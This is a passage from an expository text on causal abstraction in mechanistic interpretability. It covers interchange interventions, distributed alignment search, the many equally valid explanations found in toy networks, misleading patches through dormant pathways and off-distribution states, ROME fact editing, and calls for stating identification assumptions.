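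Many patterns of activation will then correspond to one value. For example, the outputs (3, 0) and (0, 7) both mean "different". *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) calls the set of patterns that share a value the fiber of that value. For the abstraction to hold, every pattern in a fiber must have the same effect on the algorithm's later variables. Total cholesterol fails as a variable because it doesn't meet this condition.

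Interchange intervention accuracy tests only part of this. It compares outputs but not the variables in between, and it uses only values that some input produces. It also doesn't require the researcher to know what each activation value means. As *PLOT* (2026) points out, she needs only a "handle", a specification of which states to modify and how. In the adding network, she could copy u from one run to another without knowing that 18 stands for 9.

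### Finding a variable that many units share

So far we have assumed that each variable has its own unit or group of units, which is often untrue of trained networks. Suppose the adding network has two units and computes

- u₁ = 0.6(a + b) − 0.8c
- u₂ = 0.8(a + b) + 0.6c
- output = 1.4u₂ − 0.2u₁

Neither unit alone holds a + b. Copying u₁ from (4, 5, 9) into (1, 2, 3) gives an output of 6.24, and copying u₂ gives 17.76. But 0.6u₁ + 0.8u₂ equals a + b, and 0.6u₂ − 0.8u₁ equals c. If the researcher computes these two combinations for both runs, copies only the a + b combination from the source, and converts back to units, she gets u₁ = 3 and u₂ = 9. The output is then 12, which matches the algorithm.

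We know the right combination here because we built the network. In a real network, researchers look for it with distributed alignment search, introduced by Geiger and others. They choose a layer and decide how many dimensions the variable should take up. A program starts with an arbitrary rotation of the layer's activations, which is a change of axes like the one above. It makes a swap along the chosen axes, compares the network's output with the algorithm's, and adjusts the rotation slightly to bring the two outputs closer. It repeats this over many pairs of inputs without changing the network's weights. The researchers then measure the interchange intervention accuracy on new pairs.

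An early success involved a task that psychologists use to study abstract thought. The subject sees two pairs of objects and must judge whether the pairs are alike, meaning that both match or both differ. Humans and chimpanzees can learn this, but most other animals tested have not. An obvious algorithm checks whether each pair matches and then compares the two answers. Geiger's team trained a small network on the task, but they could not map the algorithm onto groups of the network's units until they applied a rotation to one layer.

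In 2023, Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues applied the method to Alpaca, a language model, on questions such as whether a price lies between two others. Their version also learned how many dimensions each variable needed, rather than having someone choose the number. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, credits this work with making interchange interventions practical outside small, controlled settings. The method is still in use.

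### What it is to carry out a computation

Geiger and his co-authors think causal abstraction is both a way of testing hypotheses and an account of what it means for a system, whether a network or a brain, to carry out a computation. They treat computational explanation as a kind of causal explanation in Woodward's sense, in which the algorithm identifies the causes.

Philosophers have found it difficult to say what it takes to carry out a computation. An early answer was that a system's physical states must correspond to the computation's states and follow one another in the same order. Hilary Putnam and John Searle objected that, if we can choose the correspondence freely, even very simple objects would count as running almost any program. David Chalmers replied that the system's parts must also have the right causal relations to one another, including in circumstances that never arise.

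Geiger and colleagues make this reply precise. A system implements an algorithm if the algorithm is a constructive abstraction of some *translation* of the system. A translation is a one-to-one recoding of the system's variables, such as the rotation above, from a permitted class. This is a good answer to the "re-description fallacy", since two networks that both multiply matrices can still implement different algorithms. But which algorithms a network implements depends on which translations are permitted.

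### Several algorithms in one network

Even without a translation, one network can match more than one algorithm. Suppose the adding network copies a, b and c into three units and then adds them all in a single step. The researcher treats the first two units together as standing for a + b. Copying their values from the run on (4, 5, 9) into the run on (1, 2, 3) gives 4 + 5 + 3 = 12, as her hypothesis predicts. A colleague treats the last two units together as standing for b + c, copies their values instead, and gets 1 + 5 + 9 = 15, as his hypothesis predicts. Both hypotheses will score 100% on every set of pairs.

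Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for cases like this in trained networks small enough to search thoroughly. One network had two hidden layers of three units and computed "exclusive or", which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. There are many ways to compute this. One is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another is to check whether only the first input is 1 or only the second is.

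In one study, researchers started with two candidate algorithms and searched a network for internal states that matched the algorithms' variables. They found 159 perfectly accurate matches, including some for each algorithm. They also tried the opposite approach, first finding a part of the network that does the job alone and then working out what it computes. Eighty-five parts computed "exclusive or" perfectly, and each had on average about 536 consistent readings as a set of logic gates.

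The problem grew with the size of the network. When the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect matches from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect match, and none had exactly one reading. Training a network to compute several functions at once reduced the numbers, at least up to four functions. These are toy networks, and nobody can count every candidate in a large one. But in a somewhat larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 parts that could each perform those layers' computation.

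How much this matters depends on what someone wants from the explanation. In the copying network, the two researchers overwrote different pairs of units, and each correctly predicted what would happen. Their answers to what-if questions don't conflict. But they can't both be right about which pair the network adds first, a and b or b and c, and in this case neither is. Méloux and colleagues allow that someone who wants only prediction and control could accept any explanation that provides them. They compare the situation to physics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of mechanics describe different underlying quantities but predict the same motions. For someone who wants a single answer, they report that preferring the simplest explanation didn't produce one in their experiments.

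### Any algorithm in any network

The problem is much worse if every translation is allowed. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that, under certain assumptions, interchange interventions can show a perfect match between any algorithm for a task and any network that performs the task correctly. The main assumptions are that no layer loses any information about the input and that, for every possible output, each layer has some state that leads to it. The network must also be large enough for its layers to line up with the algorithm's steps.

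Roughly, the result holds because each input produces its own pattern of activations if no information is lost. A sufficiently complicated map can then act as a lookup table, labeling each pattern with the value that the algorithm's variable would have. When a researcher swaps a value between two inputs, the map supplies a pattern that leads to the output the algorithm would give. The result can fail when information is lost. For example, the two-unit adding network keeps a + b and c but loses a, so no map of that layer could match it to an algorithm that starts with b + c.

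A proof that a map exists doesn't show that anyone could find it, so Sutter and colleagues trained maps of different kinds. The most flexible were neural networks that can be run backwards. They used Pythia, a family of language models, and sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the next word should be "Juana". The algorithm's one internal variable records the order of the names.

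With flexible maps, the algorithm perfectly matched models of every size before training, when their weights were random. It also matched small models that never learned the task, though less well after training. For the model with 410 million weights, an eight-layer map gave nearly perfect accuracy at every stage of training, although the model began to succeed at the task only after about 3,000 steps. Rotations gave nearly perfect accuracy only after training was complete, and their accuracy broadly followed the model's performance.

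A random network can't be computing who received the mango, so the map must be doing much of the computation, as a probe sometimes does. The swap then arguably breaks Woodward's condition M2. If the map calculates the right answer and writes it into the activations, the output changes because of that calculation, not because of a variable already in the network.

The theorem doesn't guarantee success in practice. In the task with pairs of objects, the flexible maps matched the obvious algorithm almost perfectly at every layer, including a late one where rotations did poorly. But they stayed near 50% for an algorithm that only stores the first object. The researchers think those maps were too small.

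### Which maps to allow

The strictest proposal is to allow no recoding and look for variables only in groups of units. This would rule out the two-unit adding network, where a + b plainly has a causal role, and the network that Geiger's team trained on pairs of objects.

Most researchers instead allow rotations or other linear maps. These are convenient, and they also suit neural networks because each unit starts from a weighted sum of the previous layer's activations and can easily use a quantity that lies along one direction. Studies of subjects including arithmetic, factual recall and grammar have found variables this way. However, a search limited to linear maps can only find linear variables, so its successes don't rule out nonlinear ones. In small networks trained to repeat a sequence of symbols, Róbert Csordás and colleagues found that a pattern's direction encoded the symbol and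 its magnitude encoded the symbol's position in the sequence; a linear map can't separate the two. Geiger and his co-authors knew of no such case in a large pretrained language model.

Sutter and colleagues suggest using linear maps if there is independent reason to think the variable is linear, and otherwise weighing a map's accuracy against its complexity. They admit that they have no principled way to decide how much added complexity a gain in accuracy justifies. Researchers who used probes argued about the same trade-off for years without settling it.

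Another approach is to test the map on inputs unlike those used to fit it. When Sutter and colleagues trained a flexible map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with other names, its accuracy was low, as we would expect from a lookup table. This low accuracy is a better reason to reject the map than its nonlinearity, because it shows that the map gives wrong answers.

Geiger and his co-authors reach a similar view on philosophical grounds. They describe a circuit for the task with two pairs of objects. The circuit checks whether the first pair match but never uses the result, and it computes the final answer from all four objects in a single step. Nothing in the circuit records whether the second pair match, though one can infer this by comparing the unused check with the final answer. Under a translation built on that inference, the circuit implements the obvious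 algorithm, which checks both pairs. But to imitate setting the algorithm's variable for the first pair, one has to replace the circuit's single step with a different function, not just overwrite a value.

Geiger and his co-authors say that this circuit follows the algorithm, because the translation provides all the control over the circuit that the algorithm implies. Many people would disagree, but Geiger and his co-authors see no purely interventionist ground for excluding the circuit. Someone who wants to exclude it would also need, for example, a theory of which properties are natural or of what the circuit's states represent. They accept that the algorithm may still be a poor explanation of the circuit. If a child solves the task with shapes and faces by checking each pair, we expect her to solve it with arrows too, once she can tell up from down. An algorithm that matches a system only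 through a contrived translation gives no reason to expect the system to handle new kinds of input in this way.

This answer is principled, but if every translation counts, we learn almost nothing from the statement that a network implements an algorithm until we know the map. The restrictions on the map then depend on what someone wants to predict, and they may differ between networks and brains or from one task to another. Testing on new inputs also doesn't always identify a single algorithm. The network that copies a, b and c passes as an implementation of both a + b and b + c on any numbers.

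In *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, Lorenz and Tull (2026) define a stricter kind of abstraction. Each equation of the algorithm must match a specific part of the network, as well as give the right results under interventions. They leave open how often real examples meet this condition.

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, ask whether two networks use the same algorithm, without having to propose what that algorithm is. They make variants of each network by altering components that don't affect its behaviour, then test whether the two networks' activations are as similar to each other as each network's are to those of its own variants. They tried this on 600 networks that check whether a list contains each of the numbers from 1 to 10 exactly once. The networks used six known algorithms, four that sort the list and two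 that look for duplicates. On a scale from 0 to 1, similarity averaged 0.43 among the sorting algorithms and 0.01 between the sorting and duplicate-finding algorithms. The method still relies on the same assumption about linearity, because it counts activations as similar if a linear map turns one set into the other.

### Finding the inputs where a hypothesis holds

A hypothesis often scores well above chance but well below 100%. In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) look for the inputs it works for. They swap states between pairs of inputs in both directions and link two inputs if both swaps give the result the hypothesis predicts. They then look for large groups in which at least 98% of pairs are linked. Selecting successes afterwards could make any hypothesis look good, so they also train a classifier to predict which group a new input belongs to, and check its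 predictions with further swaps.

In one test, researchers trained a small language model to compute "(p and q) or r", where p, q and r are each true or false. The hypothesis that a certain state held the final answer scored about 78%. In the group of inputs where it worked, "p and q" was always false, so the final answer equaled r. Further searches indicated that the state held r. The researchers repeated the procedure, found separate states for the other parts, and concluded that the model computes "(p and q) or r" rather than the equivalent "(p or r) and (q or r)".

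They also gave Google's Gemma 2 lists of ten statements, such as "John fills a cup with beer", and asked about one of them. They hypothesized that the model finds the right statement by its position in the list. The hypothesis was accurate for the first three statements and the last one, but not for the six in the middle. On new inputs, it scored 90% on those selected by a rule based only on position, and 98% on those selected by a classifier that used the model's internal features. Other researchers had already noticed the difference between the ends and the middle by inspecting each position, whereas this method found it from the pattern of successful swaps.

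A third result shows why high scores within a group can be misleading. The researchers looked for a state in a version of Llama that held the language spoken in a given city. Swaps succeeded only 14.3% of the time overall, but about 98% of the time among English-speaking cities and among Spanish-speaking ones. Yet swapping the language between two English-speaking cities should change nothing, so a state with no effect would pass, just as using the source (4, 5, 6) couldn't distinguish the two sums. Li and colleagues rightly conclude that the state doesn't represent language in general, but the high scores aren't good evidence that it represents English or Spanish either.

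### Testing the tests

To test whether a measure such as interchange intervention accuracy can be trusted, researchers need systems whose correct explanation is already known. Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) assembled ten such systems in *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, including a gas of simulated particles explained by the gas laws, populations of predators and prey, an early microprocessor, and a transformer whose weights a compiler had set to carry out a known program. For each system, they also prepared explanations that were wrong in a known way, then tested which of more than thirty measures could distinguish the correct explanation from the wrong ones.

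Measures based on interventions did best. Many other measures only check whether the explanation reproduces the system's ordinary behaviour, which a wrong explanation can also do. The researchers then ran six experiments, each testing a hypothesis with a subtle flaw. Interchange intervention accuracy detected the flaw in only two. One reason is that it compares only outputs, so a hypothesis can be wrong about an intermediate variable and still get a perfect score. It also never disturbs the parts of the system that the hypothesis leaves out, so it can fail to detect that one of them affects the output.

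Their own measure, the causal abstraction error, is meant to correct both faults. It sets several variables at once, compares the system's translated result with the explanation's result, and averages the difference over many interventions. It can include intermediate variables in the comparison, and in some trials it gives random values to the parts that the explanation treats as irrelevant. It detected all six flaws, while a version without the random values missed two. This is good evidence against relying on interchange intervention accuracy alone, though the test somewhat favoured causal measures, because the researchers chose flaws that appear only under interventions or that ordinary behaviour can't reveal.

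About 30 interventions were enough to expose most of the wrong explanations. In the compiled transformers, detecting a hypothesis that failed on one input in ten took about 25 interventions, and this number grew in proportion to the rarity of the failure, regardless of the network's size. In one experiment, the random values made the correct explanation look worse and the flawed one harder to detect.

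The causal abstraction error is a single score for a system, an explanation and the map between them. Méloux and his co-authors acknowledge that an explanation can still pass if the map is made complicated enough. They require each variable in the explanation to correspond to a separate part of the system, which excludes some contrived maps but not all.

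## When interventions on internal states mislead

In one experiment by Méloux and his co-authors, setting parts of a system to random values made the correct explanation look worse. Random values can put a system into states it never reaches by itself, where it may behave differently. Experiments on a network's internal states can mislead in several other ways. Sometimes the researcher doesn't intervene on the variable she has in mind, or she does but draws the wrong conclusion from the result.

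### States that no input produces

Ordinary patching can also create such off-distribution states. Suppose a layer has two units, and its activations on ordinary inputs fill a disc of radius 1 around (0, 0). Copying the first unit's value from the state (1, 0) into the state (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and therefore outside the disc. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* that, for any convex region except a box whose sides line up with the units, patching unit by unit will eventually produce a state outside the region.

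They also patched activations in Llama and a model based on it, using three methods, and compared the results with natural activations. One method adds the difference between the average activations for two conditions. Another replaces an activation with its reconstruction by a sparse autoencoder, a second network that describes activations as combinations of a few patterns from a large set. The third is distributed alignment search. For each method, they estimated how far the patched activations would have to move, on average, to match the natural ones. This distance was always greater than the distance between two sets of natural activations, even though such methods often change the network's answers in the predicted way. Other researchers have multiplied the strength of a pattern by as much as 15, which probably takes a network even further from its ordinary states.

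An intervention on an activation can meet all of Woodward's conditions even if it sets the activation far outside the range that ordinary inputs produce. The result is then true of the network in that state, but it may not show how the network handles ordinary inputs.

An unusual state is harmless if the rest of the network ignores what is unusual about it. If the next layer multiplies the activations h by a table of weights W, and a patch adds a change v for which Wv = 0, then

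W(h + v) = Wh + Wv = Wh

and nothing later can differ. For example, if the next layer uses only the sum of two units, adding 5 to one and subtracting 5 from the other makes no difference. Grant and colleagues stress that harmlessness depends on the claim. The same patch would be misleading in a study of what each of the two units contributes to the sum.

In a small network built as an example, an unusual state does cause trouble. The network answers "A" if the sum of three units is above 0. It receives two kinds of A input and two kinds of B input. A researcher takes the average difference between A and B in the previous layer and adds it to the activations for each B input.

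| Input | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, first kind | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A, second kind | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B, either kind | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, first kind, after the patch | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B, second kind, after the patch | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Both kinds of B input now come out as "A", but for the first kind the answer changed only because unit 3 switched on, which no natural input causes. She might still think she has found what the network uses to recognize A. The patch breaks M2 if we treat it as an intervention on the network's ordinary way of recognizing A, because it affects the output by another route.

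An unusual state may also have effects that a test misses. In a larger version of this network, the patched state gives "A" until a signal from elsewhere rises above 0.75, and then it gives a third answer, "C". In natural states, a signal just above 0.75 is too weak to produce "C". A researcher who tested the patch only with signals below 0.75 would think it worked as intended.

Grant and colleagues' remedy is to add a penalty to distributed alignment search:

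total loss = loss from wrong outputs + ε × distance from natural states

The program searches for the rotation with the smallest total loss. It measures the distance between the patched activation and the average activation for natural inputs where the algorithm's variables already have the values the patch should produce. When Grant and colleagues repeated the 2023 experiment with Alpaca, giving this distance a small weight ε in the loss made the patched states more natural without reducing interchange intervention accuracy. In an artificial task with ten classes, searching by distance alone reduced the divergence from 0.032 to 0.007 and kept accuracy above 99%. The resulting rotations also worked better on classes not used in the search.

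Grant and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty makes hidden pathways less likely but doesn't exclude them. They also have no general method for telling harmful from harmless divergence. The average may also be a poor target. In the network above, the average of the two A states gives a sum of 0, so the network would not classify it as A.

### Dormant pathways

A patch can even create the variable that a researcher hopes to find. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show this with a network that copies its input:

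- h1 = x
- h2 = 0
- h3 = x
- output = 2 × h2 + h3

The unit h1 varies with the input but is disconnected from the output. The unit h2 is dormant, meaning it could affect the output but never varies. Only h3 passes the input on to the output.

Now suppose that a researcher patches a direction in which h1 and h2 increase together, v = (0.71, 0.71, 0). The rule is

patched state = base + ((source − base) · v) v

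With a base input of 1 and a source input of 5, the two states are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5), and the patched state is (3, 2, 1). The output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as if she had patched h3. The two patches give matching outputs for every pair of inputs. The value along the patched direction varies with the input because of h1 and affects the output because of h2, although neither unit normally both varies and affects the output.

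Makelov and colleagues found a similar pattern in GPT-2 Small. The model can complete sentences such as "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave some milk to" with the name "Mary". Kevin Wang and colleagues had already traced how it does this. Attention heads in layers 7 and 8 record whether the repeated name came first or second, and heads in later layers use this to choose the other name. The record travels in the residual stream, a running total to which each layer adds its output. Layer 8 also has a block of 3,072 ordinary units that seemed to contribute almost nothing to this task. The model reduces these units' activations to 768 numbers before adding them to the stream, so at least 2,304 of the block's dimensions cannot affect any later computation.

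The researchers used distributed alignment search to find two directions, one in the residual stream and one in the block of units, along which a swap would make the model behave as if the names had changed places. They measured how much each swap reduced the gap between the scores for the right and wrong names. A reduction above 100% means that the model prefers the wrong name on average.

| What they swapped | Residual stream | Units in layer 8 |
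|---|---|---|
| Everything | 123.6% | −8% |
| The direction that the search found | 140.7% | 46.7% |
| That direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 13.5% |

For the residual stream, the researchers defined the disconnected part as whatever the three main heads that choose the name cannot read. Removing it made little difference. In the block of units, by contrast, most of the effect depended on the disconnected part, and swapping all the units together made the network favor the right name slightly more. When the researchers replaced the block's weights with random ones, the search could find an even more effective direction. So a search limited to linear maps can still find a variable that the network doesn't use.

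The swap in layer 8 is a sound intervention on that direction, but it fails M2 as an intervention on the model's record of the names' order, because it changes the answer without going through the record. Makelov and colleagues think directions in the residual stream are safer. Everything the model adds at that position in the text goes into the stream, so no earlier component can send the information around the patch.

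### Is it an illusion?

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to calling these results illusions. They see the results as discoveries about how networks spread information over many units. Inputs make activations vary in both connected and disconnected directions, so in their view a genuine variable can easily have a disconnected part.

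They support this by applying the test to h3 in the small network. h3's direction is (0, 0, 1), and removing its disconnected part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with that gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so the test seems to reject the one direction that everyone accepts. But the patching rule requires a direction of length 1, and this one is shorter. Wu and colleagues say that restoring the length would make the loss larger, but the patched state is then (1, 1.6, 1.8) and the output is 5 again. The suspect direction also passes the test once we restore its length, so the test still doesn't distinguish it from h3's direction. Both sides accept that the small network can be described in more than one way. If we choose different axes for its three units, the suspect direction plays the role that h3 played.

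The results for GPT-2 are more informative. Wu and colleagues point out that swapping the direction in layer 8 changed the model's answer only 4.2% of the time, compared with 74.8% for the direction in the residual stream. They consider the layer 8 result a failure to find anything. They also object to measuring how far a swap closes the gap between scores, because a swap that lowered the probability of the right name from 50.5% to 50.25% would close about half the gap without changing the answer. Makelov and colleagues had already defended this measure in their original paper, arguing that several components usually contribute to one answer, so closing half the gap is a lot for a single component.

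Makelov and colleagues reported the same effect for facts, such as the location of the Eiffel Tower. They fitted each direction to a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues rightly object that such a direction might not work for any other facts. The result for names is stronger, because Makelov and colleagues tested that direction on new names and sentences. One direction in layer 8 is unlikely to carry the record in ordinary runs, since swapping the whole block doesn't make the wrong name more likely. The block might contain two copies of the record that cancel out. But Makelov and colleagues expect to find such directions in every block between two components that communicate, and they doubt that networks would have so many cancelling copies.

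### Causes that stand in for each other

A correctly performed intervention can fail to reveal a unit's causal role. Suppose that the output is 1 if either of two units, A and B, is 1, and that both are 1 on some input. Removing either unit alone leaves the output at 1, so someone who tested them separately would conclude that neither has any role. But if B is first held at 0, removing A lowers the output from 1 to 0.

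Every one of these changes meets M1 to M4. She saw that removing a unit had no effect and wrongly inferred that the unit has no role. With "A and B" she would make the opposite mistake. Removing either unit then lowers the output by 1, so adding the two effects gives 2, but removing both also lowers it by only 1.

In other cases, B is a backup that switches on only when A fails, like the gene complex that takes over from another. Setting A to 0 then switches B on, so the output stays the same. This doesn't violate M4, because B lies on a path from A to the output. As with the genes, holding B at 0 reveals A's direct effect.

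McGrath and colleagues reported in 2023 that ablating a component of a large language model can cause later, normally dormant components to perform its function. Wang and colleagues found "backup name mover" heads in GPT-2, which do much the same job as the main heads that select the name. A null result from ablation is therefore weak evidence that a component does nothing.

Components can also matter only in combination. Wu and colleagues tested each attention head in layer 8 for the record of the names' order, and each scored 0%. The combined output of the layer's heads scored about 48%. Together, the two heads that earlier work had identified as responsible scored less than 20%.

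Changing several components at once can reveal a backup, but a researcher who has no idea which component might be the backup faces too many combinations to test thoroughly. GPT-2 Small has 144 attention heads, which make 10,296 pairs and almost half a million groups of three. Holding many components at fixed values also makes the network more likely to end up in a state that no input produces.

### Parts that cannot change separately

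Nancy Cartwright argues that in many systems researchers can't change one mechanism and leave the rest working as before, though we have assumed so far that they can. Her best-known example is a carburettor, the device that mixes fuel and air for an engine. The shape of its chamber helps determine several causal relationships at once, because engineers save space and material by making one part do several jobs. Reshaping the chamber to alter one of these relationships therefore alters the others too. If there is no other way to make the change, the intervention will violate M4.

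Woodward and the philosopher Daniel Hausman defend the assumption that each mechanism can be changed separately, which they call modularity. They hold that this is part of what makes two mechanisms distinct, so if nobody could disrupt one equation without disrupting another, the model has divided the system in the wrong place. An interventionist can add that there is often another way to make the same change. For example, a mechanic could squirt extra fuel into the chamber without reshaping it.

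This answer works well for many experiments, but it risks making modularity true by definition. Engineers can use equations to explain how a carburettor runs, even if they can't change each equation separately. It seems better to say that they can use such equations to answer some what-if questions but not others.

A trained network fits the interventionist picture very well if the variables are its activations, because overwriting one activation leaves the equation for every other unit unchanged. This is rarely true of an engine or a brain. Changing a weight, however, changes the equations themselves. A transformer uses the same weights at every position in a text, so changing one alters an equation for every token at once.

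The picture also fits less well if the variables are properties such as a word's number or a country's capital. A layer may represent more properties than it has units. Their directions then can't all be at right angles to each other, so moving an activation along one direction also changes the reading of some other property. A better choice of axes solved this problem for the two-unit adding network, which had only two quantities to separate, but no choice of axes can completely separate three quantities in two units.

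### Finding a fact and changing it

Researchers often hope patching will show them where to modify a model. In 2022, Kevin Meng and colleagues used a form of patching to locate facts in a language model, and introduced a method, ROME, for editing them. To make a model generate text placing the Eiffel Tower in Rome, ROME changes the weights of one layer so that the layer produces a new output for "Eiffel Tower", while changing other outputs as little as possible.

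Peter Hase and colleagues found in 2023 that the place where patching located a fact in a model was a poor guide to where editing that fact worked. The editing method ROME could succeed even in layers where patching had not located the fact.

Patching changes an activation in a single run, whereas editing changes weights, and so changes what a layer does in every later run. Their results can differ and both be correct, because an edit can introduce a new signal at many points besides the one where the original signal began. Success with one therefore does not show that the other will work.

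Makelov and colleagues proposed a more specific explanation later that year. ROME adds a simple change to a layer's weights, built from two lists of numbers, a and b. If x is the layer's activation, the change adds

(b · x) a

to its output. The formula measures x along one direction and adds a fixed pattern in proportion, which is nearly what a patch along a single direction does. The researchers calculated the closest matching change to the activations for many ROME edits, and in many layers it had similar effects.

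They then removed the disconnected part of each matching direction. They scored each intervention by the fraction of the possible increase in the new answer's probability that it achieved, so a score of 1 meant the new answer became certain. Without the disconnected part, every score was below 0.001. The edits therefore seem to work largely by activating a dormant pathway. If most middle layers have such pathways, ROME should work in those layers whether or not they store the fact.

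This explains Hase and colleagues' result without implying that facts have no location in the model. But it means that a successful edit is poor evidence that the fact was stored where the edit was made. It may also help explain why editing one fact often fails to change others that follow from it, as other researchers found in 2023. For example, a model edited to say that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome might still recommend it to someone spending a day in Paris.

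### Three levels of claim

Many of these mistakes come from drawing a stronger conclusion than the experiment supports. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, sort claims about networks by three levels that Pearl distinguished:

- Association: does A correlate with B?
- Intervention: does changing A change B?
- Counterfactual: in this particular case, would changing A have changed B?

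Evidence for a claim at one level isn't enough to establish a claim at the next. For example, a language model might give some temperatures in Celsius and others in Fahrenheit. If a probe can predict the choice of unit from an activation, we know that the activation contains information about the choice, but not that the model uses the activation to choose.

Suppose overwriting the activation raises the share of answers in Celsius from 40% to 70% on a set of weather questions. This is evidence that intervening on the activation changes the model's choice of unit for questions of that kind. It doesn't show that the choice depends only on this activation, or that overwriting it would have the same effect on recipes.

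A counterfactual claim is about a single case, for example that overwriting the activation would have changed the model's answer about Oslo from Fahrenheit to Celsius. The average effect doesn't establish whether this is true. An average increase of 30 Celsius answers per 100 could come from switching 30 answers to Celsius and leaving the rest alone, or from switching 50 to Celsius and 20 to Fahrenheit.

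Joshi and colleagues think that counterfactual claims are largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. This seems too pessimistic about activations. A researcher can overwrite the activation, run the question about Oslo again with the same random choices, and look at the answer. Their caution is more convincing for claims about concepts, such as the claim that the model would have used Celsius if it had inferred that the reader was European. To check this, the researcher would need to change the activations in a way that altered only the model's inference about the reader, and she may have no way of knowing whether she has done so.

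Claims based on popular methods can go beyond the evidence. Researchers may present the patterns found by a sparse autoencoder as the model's own concepts, when the evidence shows only that a few patterns at a time can reconstruct the model's activations. They may also call a circuit the key to some behaviour because ablating it changed the behaviour on the prompts they tried. The ablation is evidence that the circuit affects the behaviour, but another circuit might have passed the same test, as shown by toy networks that had thousands of equally good explanations.

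### Stating the assumptions

Evidence can settle a causal claim only if certain conditions, called identification assumptions, hold. In a patching experiment, one such assumption is that the patch activates no dormant pathway. In *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, Lin and Liu (2026) chose ten papers on circuits, sparse autoencoders, causal abstraction and probing, including papers by Wang's and Makelov's teams, and checked whether they stated their assumptions. None had a section on identification assumptions. Six discussed some assumptions, and four stated none. Lin and Liu judged that five of the papers treated a good score on some measure as support for a causal claim without saying what would justify this, and that three more partly did so.

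One person coded these ten papers, which Lin and Liu did not choose at random. Two people coded another 30 from their titles, abstracts and basic details such as the venue. Neither found a dedicated section in any paper, but this adds little, because an abstract would seldom reveal one. The coders agreed only 57% of the time on how far a paper disclosed its assumptions, which is 0.26 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Either 19 or 26 of the 30 papers used a score in place of stated assumptions, depending on how one resolves the coders' disagreements. Lin and Liu take the low agreement as a sign that papers don't state their assumptions clearly. It could equally mean that the coding rules were unclear, or that abstracts contain too little to judge by.

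Lin and Liu's recommendation doesn't depend on the exact numbers. They want authors to say whether a claim is causal, explain what supports it, list the assumptions, test at least one, and say what would follow if the assumptions failed. Wang and colleagues, for instance, would have had to state that their circuit included every route by which GPT-2 chooses the name, and that patching opened no others. Readers would then have known to look for dormant pathways before Makelov and colleagues described them. Lin and Liu recognize that such lists could become a formality.

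A proposal from July 2026 deals with a different weakness, which is that researchers often report a score from a limited number of tests without saying how uncertain it is. If someone fixes the number of tests in advance, a standard formula gives a number that is always enough:

n = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

Here ε is the largest acceptable error and δ is the accepted chance of exceeding it. 738 tests are enough to be 95% confident that a score is within 5 percentage points of the true value. This guarantee no longer holds if the tester watches the results and stops when they look good. Asiaee therefore uses confidence intervals that stay valid however often the tester checks, and a weighting that allows more tests where failures are likely without biasing the score.

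The method also requires researchers to specify which interventions a score covers. In one test, Asiaee removed half of the 512 units in one layer of a network that reads handwritten digits, then compared the reduced networks with the original while swapping unit values between images. When each remaining unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, the best of the reduced networks agreed with the original about 99% of the time, and 64 tests were enough to certify agreement of at least 90%. At a 50% chance, it agreed only about 69% of the time, so no such guarantee was possible.

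When GPT-2 had to choose the right name, a circuit of 3 attention heads and one of 13 each recovered about 97% or slightly less of the model's normal preference for that name. Just over 100 tests were enough to certify that either circuit recovered at least 90%. This guarantee doesn't show which circuit better describes how the model chooses the name, and Asiaee says the method addresses estimation, not identification. More tests of the direction in layer 8 would likewise give a more precise figure than 46.7%, but they wouldn't show whether GPT-2 uses that direction when nobody is patching it.

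## Explaining what was learned by changing the training

Even a complete account of how GPT-2 chooses the right name would not explain why it learned to choose names that way. Dretske (2004), in *Psychological vs. Biological Explanations of Behavior*, separates two kinds of cause. A triggering cause is an event that the effect regularly follows. A structuring cause is whatever makes the triggering cause have that effect. Moving a computer mouse triggers the cursor's movement, while the hardware and programming are structuring causes. If the cursor jumps when it shouldn't, someone may have nudged the mouse or programmed the computer badly, and the two problems need different fixes.

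For a language model, the prompt triggers an answer, and the training is the main structuring cause of the model's giving such answers to such prompts. Two structural equations show the difference:

- weights = Train(data, seed)
- output = Run(input, weights)

The seed is a number that fixes the random choices in training, such as the starting weights and the order of the examples. Changing the training data can alter which inputs trigger which outputs. Adding grass to a photograph makes the cow classifier output "cow", but it might not if the training photographs had shown cows on sand as often as on grass.

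An interventionist can count both the prompt and the training as ordinary causes of an output, since changing either one while the other stays fixed can change the output. The two interact, like the gas level and the igniter on the grill, so there is usually no answer to how much of the output is due to each.

### Why watching a training run is not enough

Researchers can save copies of a network during training and see what appears when. In 2022, Catherine Olsson and colleagues used such copies to study induction heads, which are attention heads that continue a repeated pattern. If "Ada Lovelace" has appeared in a text and "Ada" appears again, an induction head finds the earlier "Ada" and makes "Lovelace" more probable as the next word. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, this ability appeared abruptly, roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens into training. In-context learning, the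 use of earlier text to predict later text, improved sharply in the same period.

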